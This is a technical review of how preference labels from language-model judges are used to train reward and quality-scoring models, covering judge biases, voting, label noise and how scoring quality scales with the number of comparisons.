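A common safeguard is to take a majority vote of several judges. Yue and Vance tried this with five judges from different developers. The jury was better than its members at separating right answers from wrong ones, but at the strictest setting it still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers about former states. After training on the jury's labels, the Qwen and Llama models refused to give 85% and 95%, respectively, of the former-state capitals they had given correctly before training.

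The vote failed because the judges made the same mistakes. When one judge rejected a correct answer on this dataset, at least two of three other judges also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. A less strict jury looked more promising, but the researchers did not train a model with it. It rejected two to four of the 12 answers, while single judges rejected four to eight.

If several judges give different bonuses for length, averaging their score gaps leaves the average bonus in the result. That bonus is close to zero only if some judges favour short texts about as strongly as others favour long ones.

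Yue and Vance also removed the judge and rewarded each model for the answer it had given most often before training. This worked about as well as using the answer key, with an average difference of 0.2 points on a 100-point scale, and the models refused only about one in ten questions about the capitals of former states. This method suits factual questions with one short answer but offers no obvious way to score essays.

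### Do scoring models inherit their judge's biases?

A clean test would be to train identical scoring models on labels from judges with different known biases, then compare their scores on the same texts. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) comes close to this by training models to imitate GPT-4 or GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges, using the teacher's preference labels and written feedback. The resulting models ranked their own teacher's answers too highly.

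To separate the effect of the labels from that of the written feedback, the researchers kept only the training examples on which both teachers had chosen the same winner, so that only the feedback differed. The bias shrank but did not disappear, and they conclude that labels and feedback both contribute. This is the most direct evidence here that a model can learn a judge's bias from the judge's labels, although ordinary scoring models are not trained on written feedback.

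*Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) compared scoring models for educational quality, each trained on ratings from one of three language models. Those trained on Gemma's ratings gave the highest scores, followed by those trained on Mistral's and then Llama's, so the scoring models had evidently learned how generous their judges were. But their rankings of documents correlated above 0.87, so a filter that keeps a fixed percentage of documents would make similar choices with any of them. Pairwise labels can't transmit generosity, because adding the same amount to every score changes no comparison. The similar rankings also don't prove that the scores are right, since the three judges may share errors, as Yue and Vance's judges did.

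A scoring model may inherit some of its judge's preferences that people cannot detect by reading the labelled texts. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) found that a biased judge could pass behavioural traits to a neutral language model solely through preference labels, which record only which text the judge preferred. The trained model generated text rather than scores, so it is unclear whether scoring models also pick up such traits.

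Audits of finished reward models find plenty of bias but can't easily trace it to a judge. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found a length bias in every reward model it tested. An older model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove that preference, sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. This reversal suggests that the training data affect the bias, but the models also differed in other ways.

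A scoring model can also learn a length preference without biased labels. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), a quality classifier trained without a judge learned to prefer short texts because its examples of good text happened to be shorter than the rest. In Wu's experiments, a reward model trained on random labels still ranked answers partly by length.

Human labels may also favor longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study in which a language model, instructed to prefer longer answers, matched about 57% of human choices in each of two public datasets. Some of those longer answers were presumably better, so the figure doesn't measure bias alone.

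A reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to how biased it is. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, added features such as confident wording or attractive formatting to the worse answer in a pair and usually reduced them in the better one. They counted how many of a model's correct choices became wrong. Two reward models were both 83% accurate on the original pairs, but the edits turned 11.4% of correct choices wrong in one and 23.3% in the other. Not all of these changes are due to bias. In the more robust model, the edits turned 288 correct choices wrong but also turned 243 wrong choices right, so its accuracy fell by only 1.5 points.

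### From labels to a reward model to a summariser

Lee and colleagues' summarisation experiment, first published in 2023, tracked the effects of label quality through a whole training pipeline. As described earlier, a detailed prompt produced better labels than a plain one, but the reward model trained on those labels agreed with people less often. The table adds the final results and a third system, whose labels came from the smallest PaLM 2 model.

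| Source of labels | Judge's human agreement | Reward model's human agreement | Summaries preferred to the baseline's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, plain prompt | 76.1% | 77.9% | 63% |
| Large model, detailed prompt | 78.0% | 74.2% | 67% |
| Smallest model, detailed prompt | 62.7% | 66.4% | 68% |

When people compared the first two systems directly, they preferred the summaries from the detailed prompt 59% of the time. The third system also did better than its reward model's agreement would suggest. That agreement was by far the lowest, but in a separate comparison the system's summaries beat the baseline's 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the detailed-prompt system.

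The experiment doesn't show that the 1.9-point gain in label quality caused the better summaries. It compared one system for each prompt, and the team chose each system's final version from four candidates, partly using a language model's verdicts and partly by hand. Another training run might have given a different result. Lee and colleagues say that firm conclusions would need more rigorous experiments.

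The figures also don't show whether the reward models were better or worse than their judges. The team measured the judges only on summary pairs where a human annotator was highly confident, and it doesn't report the same restriction for the reward models. If the reward models were tested on harder pairs, the fall from 78.0% to 74.2% may not be a real loss. The rise from 76.1% to 77.9% would then understate the real gain, which would suggest that training averaged out some of the judge's random errors.

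Systematic errors could explain the reversal. Agreement with humans counts every wrong choice equally, but a language model in training learns to produce whatever its reward model overrates. A reward model with many scattered errors may therefore be safer than one with fewer errors that all overrate the same feature. Lee and colleagues did not examine the errors in enough detail to test this.

Length accounts for part of the results. In the main experiment, the AI-labelled system's summaries averaged 164 characters and the baseline's averaged 132. Adjusting for length lowered the system's win rate against the baseline from 71% to 59%, and the detailed prompt's win rate against the plain one from 59% to 55%. The adjustment treats any benefit of length as bias, although a longer summary can cover more of the original post.

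Lee and colleagues also tried training without a reward model, having the smallest PaLM 2 model rate each summary directly during training. People preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline's 74% of the time, compared with 68% when a reward model was first trained on the same judge's labels. In a direct comparison, the version without a reward model won 60% of the time, or 56% after the adjustment for length. The reward model may have lost information from the judge, or it may have become unreliable as the summaries drifted away from those it had learned from, but these results can't separate the two explanations.

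## How scoring quality grows with the number of comparisons

More labels from the same judge average out its random errors and expose the scoring model to more kinds of text, but they don't remove the judge's systematic errors. In some studies, extra comparisons stop helping after a few thousand, in one after 200,000, and in others they still help at the largest number tested. Part of the disagreement comes from confusing the task of ranking a fixed collection of texts that the judge has already compared with the task of training a model to score new texts.

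### Ranking a fixed collection

In a fixed collection of texts, the precision of the scores depends on the number of comparisons per text. *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) ranks examples for fine-tuning language models. They had a judge pick the more valuable of two examples, compared every example seven times, and fitted a classical Bradley-Terry score to each one. They report that seven comparisons per example were enough for a stable ranking. Since each comparison covers two examples, one of their datasets, with 392,458 examples, would need about 1.4 million comparisons.

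A stable ranking can still be wrong, and the team does not report how accuracy changes with the number of comparisons. The team also needed only a coarse ranking, because it sorted the examples into five quality levels.

Seven comparisons per text leave each score quite uncertain. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a comparison provides at most 0.25 units of Fisher information, so seven provide at most 1.75. The standard error of a score is then at least 1/√1.75, or about 0.76 points. Two texts whose true scores differ by 1 point would end up in the wrong order roughly one time in six. With 28 comparisons per text, this would happen about 3% of the time.

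Larger collections need slightly more comparisons per text. *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons* (Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues, 2021) reviews several methods that recover the scores or order of N items from a number of comparisons proportional to N log N, so the number per item is proportional to log N. One reason for the logarithm is that random pairing misses some items. If 392,458 examples average seven random comparisons each, about 360 will have none. The average must rise to ln(392,458), or about 12.9, before the expected number of missed examples falls below one. Cui and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every example exactly seven comparisons.

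### Scoring texts that nobody compared

A scoring model needs far fewer comparisons per text because it uses the same weights for every text, but it needs enough different texts to learn which features the judge rewards.

Kadıoğlu and colleagues analyse a simple version of this task, in which each item has d numerical features and its true score is a weighted sum of them. For each pair, their method takes the difference between the two items' features and multiplies it by +1 or −1 according to the winner. It then averages the results and corrects for features that vary together. They prove that, ignoring constants and some logarithms, d/τ² items and dN log³(N)/τ² comparisons among N items are enough to recover the weights to within an error of τ, apart from their overall scale. If a collection only just meets these requirements, halving the error takes four times as many items and about sixteen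 times as many comparisons.

Label noise changes the constant in this formula. Noisier verdicts respond less strongly to differences in the features. If noise halves the response, the sufficient number of comparisons quadruples.

The formula greatly overstates how many comparisons practical scoring models need. It requires more comparisons than items, whereas QuRating used half as many comparisons as documents. The required number also rises as the collection grows, although extra texts should help. This happens because the proof allows the same item to appear in several pairs, which makes the comparisons statistically dependent. As an example with few items, Kadıoğlu and colleagues cite a neural network with 5.9 million parameters that learned from comparisons among 80 medical images. On new images it scored 0.92 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

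### Curves that flatten within a few thousand pairs

For the first version of *RLAIF* (2023), Google's comparison of AI and human labels, Lee, Phatale and colleagues trained reward models on random subsets of their labelled summary pairs and measured how often the models agreed with human preferences on held-out pairs. Agreement was about 60% with 128 AI-labelled pairs. With 5,000, roughly a twentieth of the dataset, it was close to the result with all the labels, which the later version of the paper gives as 74.2%. By that figure, 128 pairs would account for about two-fifths of the model's advantage over guessing.

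Reward models trained on human labels followed a similar curve, but they kept improving slightly as the number of labels grew. Systematic errors in the judge could explain this difference. The scoring model learns to copy the judge, and beyond a certain point, copying it more closely doesn't improve agreement with human preferences. The human labels also came from the same annotation project as the test labels, so the model could learn those annotators' habits. The difference was small, and the experiment covered only summaries.

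*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) used human labels throughout, so its curves show how quickly a scoring model learns when the labels contain no errors from a language-model judge. Annotators had compared survey answers by how much fear of immigration they expressed, campaign advertisements by how negative they were towards opponents, and statements in US congressional hearings by how much they grandstanded (made a political point rather than sought information). The table gives the results for DeBERTa-v3-large, a small language model. Each cell lists human agreement on single pairs, then the rank correlation with reference scores, which the researchers fitted to all the human comparisons.

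| Training pairs | Fear | Negativity | Grandstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 74%, 0.79 | 78%, 0.86 | 64%, 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 75%, 0.83 | 80%, 0.88 | 65%, 0.70 |
| 2,000 | 77%, 0.89 | 80%, 0.89 | 66%, 0.73 |
| All | 78%, 0.91 | 81%, 0.91 | 68%, 0.78 |

"All" means 2,729 pairs for fear, 6,760 for negativity and 32,308 for grandstanding. Between the first row and the last, agreement with human labels rose by only three or four points, while the rank correlation with the reference scores for fear rose from 0.79 to 0.91. Agreement alone makes quality appear to level off early, because a single human label is noisy and no model can predict the noise. The reference scores combine about 20 to 38 comparisons per text, which reduces the noise and makes improvements easier to detect.

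Scoring quality also depends on the task. With 2,000 pairs, the correlation was 0.89 for negativity but 0.73 for grandstanding, and sixteen times as many pairs raised the grandstanding correlation to only 0.78. Even so, 500 pairs were enough for this small model to rank statements by grandstanding about as well as the best prompted language model, which had 72 billion parameters.

Licht and colleagues also tested whether it helps if training pairs share texts. They compared pairs that formed a densely connected network with pairs that did not, keeping the number of texts equal, and found no consistent difference. This fits the idea that a scoring model, unlike a ranking of a fixed collection, doesn't need chains of comparisons to link its texts.

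### Edu-QuRating's plateau at 200,000 pairs

Garrod and colleagues needed far more labels before scoring quality levelled off. They sampled 200,000 documents from a web collection that others had already filtered for educational content. GPT-4.1-mini compared excerpts of up to 512 tokens on six criteria, three about quality (factual accuracy, engagement and pedagogical structure) and three about the level of the material.

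They showed each pair in both orders, as QuRating had, but took soft labels from the judge's probabilities for the answers "A" and "B" in a single run instead of averaging 20 sampled answers. This needed a twentieth of the calls, and in a test on 500 samples, the two methods' labels differed by less than 0.03 on average.

They then trained scoring models with 1.3 billion parameters on different numbers of pairs and measured the logistic loss against held-out soft labels.

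| Training pairs | Loss against the judge |
|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.307 |
| 100,000 | 0.264 |
| 200,000 | 0.245 |
| 300,000 | 0.245 |
| 400,000 | 0.244 |

Each doubling of the number of pairs, up to 200,000, lowered the loss by about 0.019. The next doubling, to 400,000, lowered it by only 0.001. Garrod and colleagues conclude that 200,000 pairs is a practical number for this model. The table supports that conclusion, but it is unclear why the improvement slowed so abruptly.

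Part of the remaining loss is unavoidable. If the judge gives a text a probability of 0.8, a model that predicts exactly 0.8 still has a loss of 0.50. The minimum depends on how often the judge is undecided, so losses on different criteria are not comparable. A scoring model for beginners' reading material, which the team built the same way, reached a loss of 0.128, but that may only mean the judge was more decisive about those texts.

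Agreement with the judge also depended on the size of the scoring model. After training on 200,000 pairs, the 1.3-billion-parameter model agreed with the judge on 89.5% of held-out pairs and a 4-billion-parameter model agreed on 91.7%, which is about a fifth fewer disagreements. The smaller model had therefore not learned everything that could be learned from those labels, and the larger one might have kept improving with more than 200,000 pairs.

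The extra pairs may also have contained few new documents. If the team drew pairs at random from its 200,000 documents, 200,000 pairs would include about 173,000 different documents and 400,000 pairs about 196,000. Doubling the number of pairs would then have increased the number of documents by only 14%. More new documents might have lowered the loss further, but the experiment did not vary the number of documents separately from the number of pairs.

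A lower loss is useful only if it leads to better decisions. The team used the larger scoring model to select documents above the median on all three quality criteria, which kept 16% of the 322 million documents. A language model trained on a mixture with this selection averaged 39.0% on nine tasks, against 38.1% with the unselected documents. A selection the team made by mistake, with a stricter threshold for pedagogical structure and looser ones for the other two criteria, gave 39.6%. Each figure comes from one training run, so the order could be due to chance, but the thresholds may matter as much as any further gain from labels.

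### The square root of a logarithm

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* gives a formula for a different measure of quality, the gold score of the answers a scoring model selects. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had varied the number of labels in their 2022 experiments but found no clear law for its effect.

The theory imagines a large stock of possible answers, each with an independent gold score from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes a random fraction p of them relevant. Someone has the results of M comparisons, chosen without knowledge of the scores or the prompt, and must select a relevant answer. The gain is the average amount by which the selected answer's score exceeds the mean. The researchers prove that

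gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the divergence budget, which limits how far selection may move the distribution of answers from the original language model's. For best-of-N, the conventional value of K is ln(N) − (N − 1)/N, which is about 3.6 when N is 100 answers and 8.0 when N is 8,192.

The number of comparisons, M, limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The labels contain no information about any other answer, so selecting one gives no gain on average. At best, the comparisons reveal the highest-scoring of the 2pM relevant answers. The expected maximum of n normal scores exceeds their mean by at most σ√(2 ln n), which grows very slowly with n. On average, the best of 10 is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2.

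The limit from K has the same form. Choosing the best of N generated answers gives a gain that again grows at most with the square root of ln N. The proof extends this to every selection method by showing that a divergence of K can raise the average score by at most σ√(2K).

Both limits apply, so the smaller one sets the maximum. Extra labels cannot raise this maximum when K is smaller. When the term with M is smaller, harder selection cannot raise it and may do harm by favouring answers that the scoring model overrates. The paper therefore recommends increasing K in line with ln(pM). If pM is 1,000, this suggests a K of about 6.9, which best-of-N reaches with roughly 2,700 answers.

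The researchers also construct a method that comes close to the limit. It picks about √(2M) answers and compares every pair among them, so 300,000 comparisons give a complete ranking of 774 answers. Although the upper limit is based on 600,000 answers, the method's gain is smaller by a factor of only about √2 when M is large, because the gain depends on the logarithm of the number of answers and ln(√M) is half of ln(M).

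In this theory, comparing two answers reveals nothing about a third, but a scoring model is meant to use such comparisons to judge other answers. All the prompts and answers in the paper's test were new, so the theorem, taken literally, predicts no gain on them. The theorem suggests a curve to try, but it doesn't explain why a scoring model should follow that curve.

### From 600 to 300,000 comparisons

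To test the curve, the team took 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot dataset and had a 4-billion-parameter language model write 600 answers to each. They paired the answers, using each one once, and had the gold scorer label the resulting 300 comparisons per prompt. They trained scoring models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and applied best-of-N to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers each. For each scoring model, they recorded the highest average gold score it reached at any N.

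For the smallest scoring model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the curve a + b√(ln M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation across ten training sizes (R² = 0.992). Curves based on √M and M fit much worse, with R² values of 0.803 and 0.571. A curve based on ln M reached 0.990, and tests could not distinguish it from the √(ln M) curve. After rescaling, the two differ by at most about 4% of the total rise over this range. With clean labels, the tests did favour √(ln M) over ln M for the models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A method that gives more weight to high-scoring answers, instead of picking the single best, produced similar fits.

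On the fitted curve, the last labels add little. Doubling from 150,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(ln M) from 3.452 to 3.551, which is 9.7% of the total rise between 600 and 300,000. The first doubling, from 600 to 1,200, provides 13.1%, so each of its labels contributes about 340 times as much as a label in the last doubling. With the plain logarithm, every doubling provides about 11%. Quality keeps improving under either formula, but under the square-root law, a second rise as large as the one from 600 to 300,000 would take about 1.2 billion comparisons.

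These figures are gains above the starting point at 600. If the total gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), the last doubling would increase it by 2.9%, but the fitted curve's intercept, a, changes this percentage.

Two features of the design limit what we can conclude from the curve about label counts. The team increased M by adding prompts, so the model trained on 600 comparisons was trained on only two prompts. The curve therefore combines the effects of more labels and more prompts, and 300,000 comparisons spread over more prompts might give a better result. The team also used the gold scorer to find the best N for each scoring model, which a developer without a gold scorer cannot do.

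### Did noise lower the curve?

The square-root curve still fitted well in the noisy runs described earlier, where about a third of the labels differed from the gold scorer's ranking. But for the smallest model, plain ln M fitted slightly better, with an R² of 0.954 against 0.951.

R² measures how closely the points follow a curve, not how high the curve is, so noise can lower the scores a lot without worsening the fit. Suppose that ten noisy labels are as useful as one clean label. Then 300,000 noisy labels would give the same result as 30,000 clean ones, which is lower than the result from 300,000 clean labels by about a third of the rise between 600 and 300,000 clean labels. The points would still lie almost exactly on a curve of the form a + b√(ln M). *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* plots the clean and noisy results but gives no fitted constants or peak scores, so its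 reported numbers don't show how much the noise lowered the scores.

The theory doesn't settle the question either. Its upper limit is the same with and without noise, because it holds even with perfect knowledge of every compared answer. With Bradley-Terry noise, the loss in the constructed method approaches zero as M grows, since each answer takes part in more comparisons. But the proof only bounds this loss, and the bound is far too loose for real datasets. With 300,000 comparisons and a noise scale equal to the standard deviation of the gold scores, the bound exceeds 30,000 standard deviations.

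### Twelve million labels that added almost nothing

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tested much larger numbers of comparisons, using preference pairs gathered from more than 40 public sources. They measured reward models on benchmarks where the better answer is known. When they added 12 million uncurated pairs to the training data, in an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs, the resulting model did no better than the one they had started from. With curated pairs, scores kept rising as the data grew.

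Random errors alone can hardly explain the flat curve. Even if 30% of the 12 million labels were randomly flipped, the full set would contain as much information about near ties as 1.9 million clean labels. More likely, the uncurated labels had shared errors, repeated information the model had already learned, or reflected preferences that don't improve benchmark scores.

People first checked labels using search engines and other tools. A group of language models then labelled more pairs, with similar human-checked examples in the prompt. The team trained a reward model on these labels, looked for pairs like those it got wrong, and repeated the process eight times, which produced about a million pairs. For the remaining millions of pairs, the team kept labels that agreed with its reward models and had the language models judge many of the others again.

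After training on about 290,000 pairs from the 16-million-pair mixture, an 8-billion-parameter reward model had a higher average score on six benchmarks than the previous best open model, which had 70 billion parameters. This result comes from an intermediate point in one training run. It is strong evidence that 12 million labels can be less useful for training than 290,000, but it doesn't isolate the effect of label accuracy, because the curation also changed which pairs the model was trained on.

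Smaller experiments on one round of curation separate some of the causes. Filtering with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human curation raised it by 2.3. In another test, human annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points, while those who followed the full procedure, with tools, raised it by 3.2. The care taken over each label therefore seems to have mattered more than whether a person made it.

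### Why the plateaus are so far apart

The curves flatten at label counts that differ by more than a factor of ten, and some don't flatten at all.

| Study | Labels | Measure of quality | Where the curve flattens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Judge, soft | Human agreement | About 5,000 |
| Garrod and colleagues | Judge, soft | Loss against the judge | About 200,000 |
| *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* | Gold scorer, hard | Gold score of selected answers | Not by 300,000 |
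| Liu and colleagues | Mixed sources, curated | Benchmark accuracy | Not within the 16-million-pair mixture |

Much of the difference probably comes from how quality is measured. Human agreement depends only on which text has the higher score, so it stops rising once the winners stop changing. The logistic loss also falls when the predicted probability for the same winner becomes more accurate. Best-of-N is even more demanding, because the scoring model must pick one excellent answer from thousands, and small improvements in how it scores the best answers can change which one it picks.

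The tasks also differ in breadth. Lee and colleagues' model compared only summaries of Reddit posts. Garrod and colleagues' model scored web pages on any subject by six criteria, and the other two studies included code and mathematics. A model for a broader task has more features to learn, and each feature appears in fewer of the pairs.

A larger scoring model can be more accurate without necessarily needing more labels. Liu and colleagues trained reward models on the same 26 million curated pairs. Those based on Qwen3 averaged 70.9% on seven benchmarks with 0.6 billion parameters and 79.3% with 8 billion. An 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1 averaged 85.8%, so the choice of starting model mattered about as much as its size. In Licht and colleagues' experiments, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model ranked the survey answers better than DeBERTa after training on 500 pairs, with a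 correlation of 0.86 against 0.79. Training on the rest of the data didn't improve the Llama model, probably because it had already learned most of what the labels could add.

One soft label can replace repeated hard labels on the same pair of texts, so counts of the two are not equivalent. If a judge prefers one text with a probability of 0.6, a single soft label can record that number, while estimating it with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 24 hard labels. A soft label does not replace comparisons of other texts.

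Random errors by the judge make the curves rise more slowly, while systematic errors lower the level at which agreement with humans flattens. Systematic errors need not affect a curve that measures agreement with the judge, so Garrod and colleagues' loss could have levelled off at 200,000 pairs whether or not GPT-4.1-mini was a good judge of teaching material.

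## Repeating labels, adding pairs or using a better judge

A team that has trained a scoring model and has money left for more labels can repeat the same query to the judge, present the same pair in the opposite order, label new pairs, or pay for a stronger judge. These options reduce different errors, so the best choice depends on why the judge is wrong.

### Three votes on one pair, or one vote on each of three

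Suppose each pair has one fixed clean label, and the judge flips it 20% of the time, independently on each call. A majority of three calls is wrong when at least two are wrong, which happens with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104. Voting therefore roughly halves the flip rate but takes three times as many calls.

Near a tie, a label with flip rate ε carries (1 − 2ε)² times as much information about the score gap as a clean label. At ε = 0.2, a single label carries 0.36 times as much as a clean one, and a majority vote of three labels on the same pair carries 0.63 times as much. Single labels on three new pairs carry 1.08 times as much in total. Repeated votes on one pair can at best recover its clean label, so at this flip rate three new pairs provide more information than any number of repeats.

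Recording how the votes split helps a little, because a unanimous vote is right 98% of the time, while a 2–1 vote is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single call. Weighting the votes accordingly raises the value of three calls from 0.63 to 0.66. At any flip rate below one half, labels on three new pairs contain at least a third more information than a majority of three votes on the same pair.

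Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) reached a similar conclusion for image classification in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*. They proved that labelling many examples once is better than labelling fewer examples repeatedly if the annotators are accurate enough. Their experiments showed the same result when unlabelled images cost almost nothing.

Each image had only one label, so they could not compare annotators with each other. Instead, they compared each annotator with the classifier as it trained, and gave less weight to those who often disagreed with it. A team could do the same with several judges that each label different pairs. This would not expose an error that most of the judges shared, because the scoring model would learn the error and agree with them.

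### When texts are expensive

A team that filters web pages gets new texts almost for free, but a team that needs student essays or long answers from a large model has to pay for them. Suppose a new pair of texts costs as much as c judge calls. Collecting a new pair and labeling it once then costs c + 1, and labeling it three times costs c + 3. With a flip rate of 20%, the information per unit of cost is 0.36/(c + 1) for single labels and 0.63/(c + 3) for majorities of three. These are equal when c is about 1.7, and above that, majorities of three give more information for the same money.

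| Flip rate | One label | Majority of three | Three new pairs | Pair cost above which the majority wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.89 | 1.92 | 4.1 calls |
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.63 | 1.08 | 1.7 calls |
| 30% | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 1.0 call |
| 40% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.7 calls |

Repeating labels becomes worthwhile sooner when the judge is noisier. In an experiment reported in *ActiveLab* (2023), simulated annotators labelled a robot-navigation dataset in batches of 100, and the advantage of allowing several labels per example grew with the annotators' error rate.

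When texts are expensive, a team can pair the ones it has in new ways instead of repeating pairs. A thousand essays form 499,500 pairs. Comparing an essay with a new partner gives a fresh verdict on that essay and information about the partner, but the scoring model's training data gains no new kinds of text.

### Errors that return on every call

Voting reduces only the errors that change from call to call. Suppose a judge has an overall flip rate of 20% because it is wrong about 10% of pairs every time and makes independent errors on the rest. A majority of three votes then lowers the rate to 13%, compared with 10.4% if all errors were independent, and no number of votes can bring it below 10%.

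New pairs can still help when the judge makes the same mistake every time it labels a given pair. If its mistakes on different pairs are unrelated, the scoring model averages them out. If the mistakes depend on a feature such as answer length, neither repeated labels nor new pairs will remove them.

Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, measured how much of a judge's inconsistency comes from each source. They collected over a million verdicts from six judges, using many wordings of the prompt, both orders, and repeated calls. For each pair, they took the probability that two randomly chosen calls disagree and split it into four parts:

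- random variation between identical calls
- the effect of the order
- the effect of the wording
- an interaction, in which the effect of the order depends on the wording.

Repeating a call averages out only the variation between identical calls. That variation made up 76% of the disagreement for a Qwen3.6 model and 89% for GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model. For Gemma-3-27B and Claude Haiku 4.5, the largest part was the effect of presentation order, which repeating calls in the same order does not reduce.

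With only a few calls, this test can easily overestimate the effect of wording, because results differ by chance alone. In a control, the researchers treated copies of one prompt as different wordings, so the true effect was zero, and called the judge twice for each copy and order. The simple estimate of the effect was 0.041. Their corrected estimate, which uses agreement between separate calls, was −0.005.

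Setting the temperature to zero makes repeating a label almost pointless, but the label can still be wrong. For Qwen3.6-27B, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the variation between calls from 0.354 to 0.006 and raised the wording effect from 0.011 to 0.054. The wording effect can rise because, if text A has a 55% chance of winning under one wording and a 45% chance under another, both verdicts are close to coin tosses at a temperature of 1. At zero, the judge always picks A under the first wording and B under the second.

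When the team took two votes in each order, the lower temperature also raised the share of 2–2 ties by about 20 percentage points, as one would expect if the judge had become more consistent in choosing a position. Whether one call or a vote is better therefore depends on the judge and the settings. On 120 new items, the researchers used a separate set of calls to choose between the two, and the chosen method did 5.9 points better on average than the other.

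### Swapping the order

A second call with the two responses swapped usually costs the same as a repeat and removes an error that a repeat would reproduce. Suppose a judge always picks the same position on 30% of pairs, spread evenly over the data, and is right on the rest. A label from one randomly chosen order is wrong 15% of the time and is worth 0.49 of a clean label. Repeating the call in that order gives the same label again. Swapping the order identifies the pairs that the judge decides by position and gives a correct label for the other 70%, so the two calls together are worth 0.70 of a clean label.

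Two new pairs, each in a random order, are worth 0.98. Swapping is therefore better than repeating, but no better than labeling new pairs when texts are free. The random order is essential because if a team always puts one model's answers first, the judge's preference for the first position becomes a preference for that model, and the scoring model can learn it.

According to *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), position bias is the main source of noise within a language-model judge. On JudgeBench, the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the two responses were swapped ranged from 40% for JudgeLM-7B to 85% for OpenAI's o1-preview. The results for Qwen3.6 and GPT-OSS show that order isn't the main source of noise for every judge, so it is worth testing a judge on a small sample before having it judge every pair in both orders.

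### Averaging sampled explanations

Self-consistency sampling has a judge write several explanations at a temperature above zero, which can lead to different verdicts, and then averages the verdicts. In 2023, Lee and colleagues tried it with the large PaLM 2 model on summaries, and the judge's agreement with humans fell. Agreement was 78.0% with a single explanation at a temperature of zero. With 16 explanations, it was 76.2% at a temperature of 0.3, 74.0% at 0.7 and 72.8% at 1.0.

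The comparison changed the temperature as well as the number of explanations. Averaging 4 explanations gave results within 0.4 points of averaging 16, so the fall was probably due to the temperature rather than the number. Lee and colleagues suspected that random sampling produces worse explanations. They did not report results for a single explanation at a temperature of 1.0, which might have agreed with people even less often than the average of 16 did. The result is evidence against raising that judge's temperature in order to vote, but not against voting. It is also three years old, and current judges reason very differently.

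The method was also expensive. Lee and colleagues estimated that in 2023 a GPT-4 label using both orders cost about 6 cents and a human label 67 cents. Sixteen explanations at the GPT-4 rate would have cost about 91 cents, more than the human label. Where votes do help, Yagubyan found diminishing returns beyond about 20 calls.

### Reading the judge's probabilities

If the judge answers with a single letter, sampling the answer repeatedly is usually unnecessary. Before choosing a word, a language model calculates a probability for every word it could write. If the provider reveals these probabilities, one call gives those for "A" and "B", which sampling 20 answers would only estimate.

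Garrod and colleagues used this shortcut for Edu-QuRating and checked it against repeated sampling on 500 examples. The two estimates differed by less than 0.03 on average, and the shortcut used a twentieth of the calls. An estimate from 20 samples has a standard error of 0.11 when the true probability is one half, so the small difference suggests that most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1. The check may therefore be weak evidence of how well the shortcut works on pairs where the judge was undecided.

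Reading the probability removes the random variation between identical calls but leaves every other error in place. It also works less well for a judge that reasons before answering. Once the judge has concluded in its explanation that B is better, the probability of "B" will be close to 1, even if the judge would have chosen A after a different explanation. For a judge that answers directly, reading the probability makes repeating the same call a waste of money, and the team can spend the savings on labelling new pairs or judging the same pairs in the opposite order.

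### Paying for a stronger judge

Lee and colleagues compared PaLM 2 judges of different sizes on summaries. The smallest agreed with human preferences 62.7% of the time and the largest 78.0%. If every disagreement were a random flip, a label from the largest judge would be worth 0.31 of a clean label and one from the smallest 0.065. The largest judge would then be the better buy if its labels cost up to about five times as much.

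Voting over nine calls to the smallest judge would match it, but only if the errors on those calls were independent. These figures are rough because some of the disagreement reflects differences between people rather than errors by the judge.

A stronger judge can also reduce errors that recur across pairs, which more labels from the same judge cannot do. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5.1 favoured elaboration far less than GPT-4o-mini did. But the benefit depends on the task, since newer judges are hardly better than older ones at predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

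Better labels do not guarantee a better final system either. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the systems trained with the smallest and largest judges did not differ significantly in how often they beat the baseline.

It makes sense to improve the prompt before paying for a larger model, though a longer prompt is not always better. With the plain prompt, asking the large PaLM 2 judge for its reasoning raised agreement from 76.1% to 77.5%. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed prompt lowered it from 77.4% to 69.8%.

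### Several judges instead of one

A team can also spend its money on different judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for n equally correlated judges, n / (1 + (n − 1) × 0.21), gives the same figure. By the same formula, however many similar judges a team adds, they can't be equivalent to more than 1/0.21, or about 4.8, independent judges.

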